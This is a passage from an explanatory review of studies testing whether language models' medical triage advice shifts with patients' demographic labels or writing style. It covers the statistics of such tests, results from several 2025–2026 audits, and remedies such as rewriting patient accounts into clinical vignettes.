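The noise floor matters most for claims about how often answers change. A test of direction already allows for random changes, which go both ways equally often. It is also much more sensitive. Suppose that, for one case, the model recommends emergency care with probability $p$ under one label and $q$ under the other. The chance that two runs under different labels disagree is $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two runs under the same label disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, and subtracting the average of those two floors leaves

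$$(p - q)^2$$

If the label raises the probability from 60% to 90%, answers change nine percentage points more often than the floor. A rise from 60% to 66% adds only 0.36 points, which few tests could detect. A study that reports only how often answers change can therefore miss a consistent six-point shift. Counting the changes in each direction over enough cases would reveal it.

Finally, the tester needs to know which answer was right, because more urgent advice corrects an error if the patient is having a heart attack but creates one if the patient has a cold. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores changes as under-triage or over-triage in its test on children's emergency cases.

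### Labels and emergency care

The best-known evidence that labels matter comes from a study that Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an account from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, the team gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds and the same clinical details. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations about triage, tests, treatment and mental-health assessment.

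UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health evaluation much more often for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, even when there was no clinical need. The models also recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. These patterns didn't match what doctors would recommend.

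*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later review, puts the excess of recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups at about six to seven times. The multiple alone isn't enough to work out how many patients are affected, because rises from 1% to 7% and from 12% to 84% are both sevenfold.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study by an overlapping team, found the same tendency in gastroenterology, but it was much weaker. The study tested ten models on 100 invented bowel and stomach cases, each in 33 labelled versions and one without a label. The odds of a mental-health referral were 1.63 times as high for a Black unhoused patient as for a patient with no label, 1.50 times as high for a Black transgender woman and 1.49 times as high for a patient with a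 low income. If a model refers an unlabelled patient 20% of the time, odds 1.5 times as high would raise that to 27%.

Depression is more common among people without a home, so a doctor might reasonably ask an unhoused patient about it, and someone could defend the extra referrals on that basis. This is a weakness in using such labels for a counterfactual test, because housing is relevant to mental health in a way that race isn't to a broken leg. But asking about depression is different from sending a patient with a bowel complaint for psychiatric assessment when another patient with the same complaint isn't sent.

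Unneeded care also does harm. A CT scan exposes the patient to radiation and can reveal a harmless lump that leads to a biopsy. Invasive procedures carry risks of bleeding and infection, and an uninsured patient may have to pay for the care. A mental-health referral can lead the next doctor to read physical symptoms as signs of anxiety, which delays the right diagnosis. The extra scans for high-income patients are equally ambiguous, because the model may have under-tested low-income patients or over-tested high-income ones.

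### The pain audit

Young and Matthews published a much more reassuring result in November 2026. They first gave six cases of acute pain to four models that a hospital can run on its own computers. They then extended the test to 24 configurations of 17 models (a configuration is one model with particular settings) and added 50 cases that a clinician had written for an earlier study. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid.

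Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons and found 25 results below the usual 5% significance threshold, where up to 69 false positives would be expected by chance. None of the 25 survived a correction for the number of comparisons in the whole study. Six survived a weaker correction for the seven comparisons within a configuration and task, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest gap in treatment occurred with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on, which offered an opioid to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to white men (95% interval 4.0 to 17.7).

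A test may find no significant difference because there is none or because the test was too weak to detect one, so the audit also estimated how large a difference the data could rule out. For pain ratings, the evidence against a large difference is convincing. On the 50 clinician-written cases, the largest difference between any group and white men was 0.17 points out of 10, and the data ruled out differences much larger than a quarter of a point.

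The results for opioid decisions are less certain. In the first part of the study, the data couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. A study cited by Hoffman and colleagues found a 17-point gap between Black and white patients with broken limbs, and a model could have reproduced that whole gap without this part of the audit detecting it. Six cases are too few to settle the question, however many times each one is run. Even if all six pointed the same way, that would happen by chance 3.1% of the time (2 of 64 possible patterns), which wouldn't be statistically significant after correction for seven comparisons.

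The 50 additional cases narrowed the range. Most differences in whether the model offered an opioid were demonstrably smaller than five points, but covering all of them still required a margin of 16.3 points. Many configurations also had little room to show a bias, since nine of the 17 tested on these cases offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time. The clinician's reference answer was to offer an opioid in every case, so the audit can't show whether models wrongly withhold or overprescribe opioids when the decision is hard. The researchers wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results and describe the analysis as exploratory.

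### The ChatGPT Health test

The audit of OpenAI's health service is closer to what a member of the public would encounter. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 vignettes and ran each in 16 versions in January 2026. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care, and whether the message included an "anchoring" statement, such as someone minimizing the symptoms (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026). The service had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

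Half of the vignettes had one correct answer. The other half were borderline, with two acceptable levels of urgency. The table shows how often the service under-triaged the clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, and how often its recommendation shifted in borderline cases.

| Change to the message | Outcome | Without the change | With the change | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
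| Patient is Black | Under-triage, clear cases | 14.3% | 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) |
| Patient is a woman | Under-triage, clear cases | 14.3% | 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) |
| Anchoring statement | Under-triage, clear cases | 17.9% | 13.4% | 0.31 (0.07–1.30) |
| Patient is Black | Shift, borderline cases | 9.6% | 7.1% | 0.61 (0.27–1.36) |
| Patient is a woman | Shift, borderline cases | 7.5% | 9.2% | 1.38 (0.63–3.06) |
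| Anchoring statement | Shift, borderline cases | 3.3% | 13.3% | 11.69 (3.74–36.57) |

None of the results for race or sex is statistically significant, but the intervals are far too wide to rule out large effects. For under-triage, the data are compatible with anything from half the odds to more than seven times the odds, both for Black patients and for women.

The mix of cases explains much of this imprecision. ChatGPT Health gave 35 under-triaged answers in the clear cases. Of these, 28 came from the 32 runs of a single asthma scenario, whoever the patient was. Another five came from a scenario about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and only two came from the 160 runs of the five less urgent scenarios. Hardly any of these cases were borderline enough for race or sex to change the answer.

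The message also named race only when the patient was Black, so the test compares "Black" with no mention of race. Each version ran only once, so we can't tell how much the answers would vary between identical runs. This is less of a problem than it would be for a simple count of changed answers, because under-triage is a change in one direction, and random variation mostly widens the interval around the estimate.

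The anchoring statement clearly had an effect in borderline cases, but the size of that effect is uncertain, with an interval from under four to over 36. In the clear cases, under-triage was slightly less common with the statement, and the difference wasn't significant, so the test doesn't show that playing down symptoms generally makes the service miss emergencies. OpenAI has revised the service since the test.

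### Demographic prefixes and exam questions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) reports that demographic labels change a fifth of models' answers. The study added a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to the start of 150 questions from US medical licensing exams, then compared each of six models' answers with the same model's answer to the original question. The answers differed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

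The paper reports no noise floor, although the models ran with some randomness and the researchers could have calculated one from their ten runs of every question. The prefix would explain nearly all of the changes if these models were as consistent as the most consistent in *Instability Floors*, but noise alone could explain all of them if the models were only as consistent as the least consistent there.

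Some prefixes also contradicted the case. One prompt introduced a 45-year-old white man and then, in the same sentence, described the patient as a 25-year-old woman. A model that changes its answer to that prompt isn't necessarily responding to race or sex. The paper reports an overall rate of 20.3%, but its separate rates for the six models range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%. The average should equal the overall rate because each model contributed the same number of comparisons.

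The paper reports the direction of some changes. For MedGemma 27B, the most accurate of the six models, an automated classifier labelled 47 of 68 changes as moves towards more aggressive care, though no clinician checked those labels. The study gives a good reason to test these models properly, but the 20.3% figure isn't an estimate of bias.

### Whether the model knows when to hesitate

Identity can also affect how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. This matters where a hospital lets a system handle high-confidence cases and passes the rest to a clinician. In *Calibrated?*, a paper at the ACL conference on language technology, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested nine models on 2,364 exam questions, adding one sentence to each, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual".

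They measured confidence by asking each question ten times and checking how closely the answers agreed. Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, nine of one answer and one of another give about 0.77, and an even spread over all four options would give 0. They then calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence has a squared difference of 0.81, while a right one has 0.01, so lower scores are better.

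The same test with "heterosexual" in the sentence served as a control. The table shows accuracy changes in percentage points for five of the nine models.

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy change, "heterosexual" | Accuracy change, "homosexual" | Brier score change, "heterosexual" | Brier score change, "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.6% | +6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −1.7 | −2.9 | +13.6% | +29.3% |
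| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −1.4 | −3.1 | +9.0% | +10.8% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.7 | −7.2 | +13.5% | +32.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.6% | +0.7 | −0.3 | +1.0% | +3.7% |

In eight of the nine models, accuracy fell a little even with the control, "heterosexual", so part of the drop may come from adding any irrelevant sentence. With "homosexual", GPT-5.1's accuracy fell further by about half a percentage point, or 13 questions. For OpenBioLLM-70B the extra loss was 4.6 points, which is hard to dismiss. The percentage changes in Brier score look large partly because the starting scores were small. For example, a 29.3% rise takes Llama-3.1-70B from 0.08 to about 0.10.

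When the patient was described as "homosexual", GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3.1 points but its confidence fell by only 0.1. A hospital that used the model's confidence to decide which answers a clinician should review would therefore catch hardly any of the new errors.

The effect on GPT-5.1 grew when Testoni and Calixto removed the answer options. Its accuracy fell by 3.8 points when the added sentence described the patient as "homosexual" and by 0.6 points when it used "heterosexual". In one case, it correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease without the added sentence. When the sentence described him as homosexual, it attributed the failure to HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and its confidence remained high.

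### Why the results disagree

Newer models may be less biased. Young and Matthews point out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients' pain differently depending on race and gender, while a later test of GPT-4 and Gemini showed no such effect. They suggest that training models to follow instructions and respond carefully has removed the most direct form of the bias. This may explain some of the difference between their results and those of Omar and colleagues.

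*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested three recent models on one set of neurological symptoms, with 30 runs for each patient. For a 25-year-old man, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended emergency care in 97% of runs, GPT-5.4-mini in 67% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 23%. For a 25-year-old woman with identical symptoms, the figures were 7%, 7% and 0%. These gaps are much larger than random variation over 30 runs would explain, at least for the first two models. The models rated the symptoms as about equally severe but explained them with different diagnoses. Some neurological conditions are more common in young women, which might justify a different list of causes, but not necessarily lower urgency. The gap disappeared when the patients were 65. The results show that recent models can still make such errors, but one set of symptoms can't show how common they are.

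The studies also varied different patient characteristics. The pain audit and the ChatGPT Health test varied race and sex, while Omar and colleagues and Levartovsky and colleagues found their largest effects for housing, income, sexual orientation or transgender identity. Similarly, in an emergency triage study that Young and Matthews cite, homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led models to give patients harmfully wrong priority, but race, language and insurance didn't. Developers may have worked harder to reduce bias related to race than to homelessness, though nobody has tested that explanation.

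The way a prompt conveys a patient's identity can affect the result, even when the identity is the same. In the pain audit, average pain ratings were higher for Black patients than for white patients in 15 of 17 configurations with an explicit label and 12 of 17 with a name. The typical difference was only a few hundredths of a point, but every result that remained statistically significant after correction within a configuration involved a label. Young and Matthews also cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about bias. A patient's way of writing can separately affect clinical judgement, and tests that vary only labels or names don't measure that effect.

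The type of task is another reason. A request for a number and a one-word drug class leaves a model little room to construct a narrative about the patient, whereas free text leaves more, as the kidney case suggests. Large samples can also make trivial differences statistically significant. Saravi and colleagues analysed 25,380 assessments and found that GPT-5.4 proposed more invasive dental treatment for Hispanic patients, by 0.05 of a step on a five-step scale. No shift on any of their scales exceeded 0.06 of a step, but the three models they tested agreed on the diagnosis only slightly more often than expected by chance.

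The choice of system can matter more to a patient than the identity label does. In the pain audit, the share of answers giving a white man the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Gemma 3 12B alone chose that dose 6% of the time as a compressed copy on a local computer and 31% of the time as a fuller copy from a commercial provider. The two copies also ran on different software, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Still, a hospital can't assume that a test of one copy applies to another, so it has to test the system its patients will use and retest it after each update.

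## Testing whether the patient's way of writing changes clinical judgement

A model may give the same advice whether a patient is labelled "Black" or "white" and still advise two patients differently because of how they write. Tests that state the patient's identity miss this because their cases are usually written in a clinician's tidy prose, not the patient's own words. Dialect, spelling, hesitancy and metaphor vary with region, schooling, age, sex and first language, so a model that responds to these features can treat groups differently even when no label is given.

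Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 30 cases written by doctors, varying the patient's demographics and how the referral described the patient. When the referral described the patient as anxious, the models attributed the symptoms to psychological causes in 13.1% of answers, up from 4.5%. Race, income and a language barrier had no detectable effect, although the researchers had expected demographics to matter most, as in the emergency department study that Omar had published the year before. With only 30 cases, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of race.

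Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, suggest a reason for the mismatch. Tests that change a name or another stated attribute have driven much of the work on removing bias from newer models, and nobody knows how well that work carries over to cues in the writing itself. They cite an experiment in which models recommended harsher sentences for defendants who tweeted in African American English than for those who tweeted in standard English.

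Hiding these cues isn't practical in a system that adapts its wording. To choose "heart tracing" over "ECG" for a patient, a model uses the way she writes, and the same information is available when it assesses how urgent her case is. A developer can delete a race field from a record but can't delete the patient's message, because it is the only account of her symptoms.

People who triage messages seem to respond to writing style too. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor Responds* describes a study of 3.6 million message threads from 511,020 patients. Black patients were 3.7 percentage points less likely than white patients to get a reply from the clinician they wrote to, a relative reduction of 11.6% according to HealthDay's *Factors Identified in Disparities of Response to Patient Messages* (2026). Writing style statistically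 accounted for 48% of that gap, while the content of the messages explained little of it. Medical Economics reports that clinicians answered 38.7% of messages that opened with the clinician's last name and 25.7% of those with no greeting. The greeting may not cause the reply, since patients who address a clinician by name may also know that clinician better. But a model trained to triage messages using records like these could still learn to favour a polite opening.

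### Rewriting a case without changing its facts

A tester rewrites each case in a different style, keeps the clinical facts the same, and compares the model's answers to the two versions. Keeping the facts the same is difficult. The message about chest tightness reads: "It comes on when I climb the stairs and goes when I sit down." A tester could add misspellings ("comes on wen im goin up the stairs, goes wen i sit down") or a hesitant opening such as "Sorry to bother you" without changing the facts. But "it might come on when I climb the stairs" makes the link with exertion less certain, and that link is the main reason to suspect angina. A metaphor can also add a fact. "Like a belt somebody keeps tightening" describes a squeezing sensation, which suggests a heart problem more strongly than the original message did.

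Clinicians therefore need to check the rewritten case for added facts as well as missing ones. They can use the two-way check that Alkaeed and colleagues applied to exam questions, in which each version must follow from the other. They can also ask doctors who haven't seen the original what they would advise on the rewritten version. If their advice differs from other doctors' advice on the original, the rewriting may have changed the case, and the tester should repair or discard the rewritten version.

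The tester should also include a neutral rewording, which changes the sentences but keeps the style. Models sometimes change their answers after any rewording, so the effect of a hesitant style is the change it produces minus the change produced by the neutral rewording. Rerunning the identical message measures only the random variation between runs, not the effect of rewording.

A test needs to compare both the model's accuracy and its advice across writing styles, because accuracy can stay the same while the errors become more dangerous. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients who write plainly, and wrongly sends ten home and ten to hospital. If the same patients write hesitantly, it might still be right about 80 but wrongly send 18 home and two to hospital.

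The styles should come from real messages where possible. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, with 41 test cases written by physicians. The real messages had a lower reading level (US school grade 4.6 against 5.8), and 59.1% contained colloquialisms, compared with 19.5% of the physicians' cases. The physicians used more abbreviations than the patients, so an imitation of informal writing can be wrong in unexpected ways. Basu and colleagues also tested several triage tools on the real messages, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best-balanced single tool caught 59.4% of the hazards and correctly cleared 59.2% of the harmless messages. Basu and colleagues didn't rewrite the messages, so something other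 than writing style may have made them difficult.

### Nine small changes to patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine changes to patients' messages. One swapped the patient's gender and another removed every sign of it. Two made the language more uncertain or more "colourful", meaning dramatic or emotional. The other five added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put the text entirely in lower or upper case. The researchers chose these changes to imitate groups such as anxious patients, people with limited English and people less at ease with computers.

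The messages came from 61 invented cancer patients and 147 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. The researchers had removed cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med each answered every message three times. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far behind the systems that patients use now.

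Another copy of the smaller Llama model then read each answer and recorded whether it told the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other resource. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the advice about managing the problem at home changed than it did when the researchers reran the original message.

| Change to the message | Advice on self-care changed | Changed towards less care | Changed wrongly towards less care |
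|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The paper reports an average shift in self-care advice of about 7 to 9%. Colourful language had the largest effect, and it moved about as many answers towards more care as towards less. Uncertain language moved roughly twice as many answers towards more care as towards less. Nearly all the answers that changed with lower case moved towards less care. Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice about as often as adding typing errors did. Much of the swap's effect may therefore come from editing the text rather than from gender itself.

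Advice about seeing a clinician changed less often, but the changes leaned more clearly towards less care. Compared with identical runs, changes towards less care rose by an average of 3.8 points and changes of any kind by only 2.8, so changes towards more care became rarer. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, which is why the researchers counted wrongful reductions in care separately.

Women fared worse than men on several of these measures. After most of the changes, the models altered their advice on seeing a clinician more often for women, and more often failed to recommend a visit to women who needed one. When the text had extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Self-care advice varied more for men, but the models wrongly told more women to manage at home.

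Gourabathina and colleagues also removed all signs of gender from the messages and asked each model to guess the writer's gender. Patients the models guessed were women had similar disadvantages. This is consistent with the models using cues in the writing, but it doesn't establish that they did. The men and women compared were different people with different complaints, so unlike a counterfactual test, this comparison can't separate the effect of a patient's sex from that of their medical problem.

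The researchers also tested seven of the changes on 1,333 clinician-written cases, some presented as conversations between a model and a simulated patient. Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7% whether they swapped the patient's gender, added typing errors or put everything in capitals. Such a uniform drop is strange if each change imitates a different kind of patient, and it suggests that the models perform worse on edited text in general or that the edited versions share some other feature.

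The smaller Llama model both wrote the gender and tone changes and judged the answers, although the researchers checked its work by hand. They had doctors' answers for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. They say they aimed to show that answers change, and that the direction of any particular effect may not hold in another test.

### Comparing models with physicians

Doctors might also change their advice when a patient sounds dramatic. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested this by giving original and rewritten cases to ten physicians and five models released in 2024 and 2025. Each physician saw only one version of any case. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians on the original case.

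On the original cases, GPT-4o matched that answer 91.7% of the time and the physicians matched it 90.5% of the time. Making the patient's tone more colourful lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. Three of the models with high scores on the original cases lost more accuracy from changes in tone than from changes in gender. MedGemma-27B had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points. A hospital that chose a model by its score on cleanly written cases could therefore easily pick one that performs badly with real patients.

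The rewriting may have changed some of the cases themselves, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions. The table shows the average change in accuracy after rewriting, in percentage points.

| | Manage at home? | See a clinician? | Test or referral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
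| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The researchers kept only the cases where the physicians had been steady, which partly explains the physicians' strong results in this table, so the models' results are more informative. GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on average, so some of its larger drop on the full set may reflect cases that really had changed. Qwen and DeepSeek still lost a great deal. The researchers acknowledge that this filter is imperfect, because two versions can lead to the same yes-or-no answer and still differ medically.

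The models' errors also went in a different direction from those in the 2025 study. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the message often made this worse. The two studies used different models and counted errors differently, so a patient who writes dramatically can't know whether a chatbot will take her more or less seriously.

### Whole conversations instead of rewritten messages

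Kearney and colleagues used real conversations instead of rewritten messages, which are artificial. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from a dataset that records each person's age, sex, ethnicity and other details. They added the same question to the end of each conversation, such as whether to seek medical help for a particular symptom, so any difference in the answers had to come from the earlier conversation. This setup resembles a chatbot that remembers what a user said in earlier conversations.

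The study used 102 medical questions, and a doctor had confirmed that the right answers didn't depend on who was asking. It also selected the questions on which each model was least certain, where an influence would be easiest to see. For each question, it recorded the probabilities that two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, assigned to "yes" and "no".

Llama 3 answered Black and white users differently on a little under half of the medical questions; chance alone would produce a difference on about 5%. Both models tended to recommend medical attention more often to non-white users than to white users, except for people of mixed ethnicity, who got that advice less often. Older users were also less likely to be told to see a doctor for the same symptoms. This error is especially worrying because serious illness is more common at their age. Qwen3 recommended care significantly less often to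 non-binary users than to men.

The average shifts were small. For sex and ethnicity, they were roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). A shift of 0.1 would raise the chance of being advised to see a doctor from 50% to 52.5%. With thousands of conversations per question, even a difference this small can be statistically significant. It would change only a small share of answers, but in a service with millions of users it would still affect many people.

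The study can't isolate writing style, because the conversations also differ in what people said. Some users may have stated their age or religion, and many of the conversations were about the user's values or a controversial topic. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the results may not apply to African Americans. A thorough tester would use both this method, which uses real language, and a rewriting test, which has to imitate the style but controls what the patient says.

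### The same case in three voices

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model rewrite whole cases from 1,000 US medical licensing exam questions as patients might tell them, in three voices. (The paper also appears with the subtitle *Clinical Language Models Lose Accuracy When Patients Speak for Themselves*.) The clinical voice stayed close to the original. The patient talks about money and work in the socioeconomic voice, and about family and tradition in the cultural voice, which also describes the body in metaphors. None of the retellings named a race or an income.

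A second check by a language model confirmed that every original fact was present. Three physicians then reviewed the retellings of 100 questions and found no omitted or altered facts across 900 ratings.

Twelve open models, which anyone can download and run, answered all 3,000 versions. Their average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinical voice, 54.6% with the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% with the cultural voice. The pooled drop in accuracy for the two patient voices was 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 8.2 to 11.0), or about 26% more wrong answers. Every model did worse with both patient voices than with the clinical voice. Larger models were more accurate, but their accuracy dropped by about as much, though the largest had only 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. A model trained for medicine had the second-largest drop.

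One case concerns a 53-year-old shopkeeper who has become rude to customers, struggles with money and can't find words. He has Pick's disease, a dementia that affects behaviour and language early. In the clinical version, he denies hallucinations, and eight of 11 models gave the correct diagnosis. In the cultural version, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of the 11 models chose Lewy body dementia for this version, which typically causes visual hallucinations, and two chose Pick's disease.

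Singh and colleagues conclude that the models read the metaphor as a symptom, but their third version makes this less certain. In that version, written in the socioeconomic voice, the man says he "ain't seeing things" and doesn't mention phantoms or spirits, yet the models gave the same spread of wrong answers. It also ended with the full original case, including the statement that he had no hallucinations. The metaphor may have misled the models in the version that used it, but something else must have misled them in this one.

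The researchers stress that the patient versions differed from the clinical ones in more than voice. They were more than twice as long (261 and 301 words on average, against 117) and written in the first person. About half didn't give the patient's age as a number, and most added some clinically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. The researchers also set the retelling model to write the patient versions with more randomness.

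Singh and colleagues checked several of these differences separately. The loss was 9.4 points for the shorter retellings, 9.8 for the longer ones, and 9.4 where neither patient version added more than one relevant detail. When both patient versions gave the age as a number, the loss was 8.5 points. In the 106 cases that met the strictest conditions on age and added detail, it fell to 6.5 points (2.6 to 10.5), still clearly above zero. It was 6.8 points in the 84 cases where the socioeconomic version contained the whole original text, so missing facts can't be the only cause. Nobody has yet compared these versions with a neutral retelling of the same length and randomness, so Singh and colleagues claim only that models are sensitive to these particular retellings.

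The voices may not closely resemble real patients either. The physicians rated the cultural versions as the least realistic, and nobody from the communities concerned reviewed them. Most shopkeepers would not say that names hide from their tongue like shy birds, and a real patient's plainer account might cause less trouble.

### What reduced the loss

Singh and colleagues tried several remedies on the 11 models that could carry them out. The table gives average accuracy.

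| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Both of these together | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewrite as a clinical vignette, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Fill in a fixed form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
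| Fixed form plus extra reasoning and medical tools | 53.5% | 49.5% | 4.0 |

An instruction to ignore the patient's language, health literacy and culture narrowed the gap by only 1.3 points, and it did so by making answers to prompts written in the clinical voice worse. The researchers tried only one wording, so another may work better.

Rewriting worked much better. The model first turned the patient's account into a clinical vignette, then answered from the vignette alone. This halved the gap and raised accuracy by 3.9 points for the patient voices, but lowered it by 1.2 points for the clinical voice. In the shopkeeper's case, the number of models with the right diagnosis rose from two to eight for the cultural voice and from two to five for the socioeconomic one. Part of the average gain came from repeating the exam's own question at the second step, but most of the gain remained in cases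 where the patient's version already included that question.

The last row has the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy for everyone. A reviewer who looked only at the gap would choose it, even though patients who write in their own voice would get worse answers than with no intervention. The fixed form kept only about 72% of the facts in the patient voices, while the rewritten vignettes kept more than 80%.

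Rewriting can also introduce errors, because models fill gaps with details that vignettes usually contain. In 34% of the rewritten patient accounts, models stated an age that the patient hadn't given as a number, and half of those ages were wrong by eight years or more. They invented a vital sign, test result or dose in 29% of the socioeconomic rewrites and 19% of the cultural ones. Each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting the rewrite to values in the patient's text and keeping that text visible to the clinician.

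### When the patient's manner is evidence

The rewriting instruction also told models to drop emotions, family pressures, money worries and who brought the patient in, but some of these details are medical information. The shopkeeper's son brought him in because his father's character had changed, and relatives often notice this kind of dementia before the patient does. Money worries matter if a patient has been skipping doses to save insulin.

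By Bayes' rule, a patient's manner is evidence of a disease if it is more common among people with the disease than among similar people without it. Confusion often meets this standard, since a message that trails off into jumbled words could come from someone with a stroke, very low blood sugar or a severe infection. The same spelling is not evidence of a brain problem if the patient has always written that way or is writing in a third language. The relevant evidence is a change from the patient's usual writing, which a model can detect only if it has earlier messages to compare.

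A patient's or caller's distress can also be clinical evidence. *Navigating Emergency Care After Injury*, a study of refugees and asylum seekers in England and Wales, quotes a mother who couldn't understand an emergency call handler's repeated questions. As her son's skin turned blue, she started to shout, "Please come now." A system that treated her shouting as a dramatic style would have discarded the clearest sign of urgency it had, and one that treated her failure to answer as vagueness might also have missed the urgency.

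Anxiety is harder to interpret, because it can be a cause of symptoms, a result of them, or just the way someone writes. Panic attacks do cause chest tightness, so an anxious message from the 52-year-old could justify adding panic to the list of possible causes, but not removing angina from it or seeing her next week instead of today. Heart attacks also frighten people, and her chance of having one is still well above the threshold for emergency assessment. The rise in psychological explanations that Omar and colleagues found is therefore worrying.

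A patient's fears may also be evidence of what the patient wants. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, ChatGPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 67 real cases of brain aneurysms that hadn't burst. An aneurysm is a weak bulge in an artery, and doctors have to weigh the risk that it will burst against the risk of operating. The researchers presented each case as a clinical vignette, as a neutral account by the patient, and as the same account with an added sentence about fear of treatment or fear of going without it.

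In each comparison, between 78% and 97% of definite recommendations stayed the same. Moving from the vignette to the patient's neutral account shifted 20 recommendations towards the hospital team's decision and 18 away from it. Adding anxiety shifted ten towards it and 18 away, an imbalance that could easily be chance (McNemar's test gives 8²/28, or about 2.3). Claude showed the clearest effect. In ten cases it switched from recommending treatment to giving no definite recommendation when the patient feared treatment, and no cases changed in the other direction. That may be reasonable when the decision is so finely balanced, but it would be much less so if the aneurysm had just burst.

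A model can also use a patient's style to interpret her words. A stoical patient's "bit of discomfort" may mean the same as an anxious patient's "agony". *BayesBench* (2026) includes a triage test in which simulated patients exaggerate or play down their symptoms, and the true urgency doesn't depend on their style. The models first had to infer the patient's style, then rate the urgency with that style stated in the prompt. Stating the style reduced errors in several of the medium-sized and larger models. Outside a simulation, there is a risk that a model might assume a woman exaggerates because she is a woman, when it should infer her style from what she has written.

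A test set therefore needs some cases in which the patient's way of writing should change the answer. A tester could write a conversation in which the patient starts clearly and becomes confused halfway through, and check that the model then gives more urgent advice. A model that ignored how a patient writes would pass all the rewriting tests but miss this sign of a stroke.

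## Checking that adapted wording keeps the medical content

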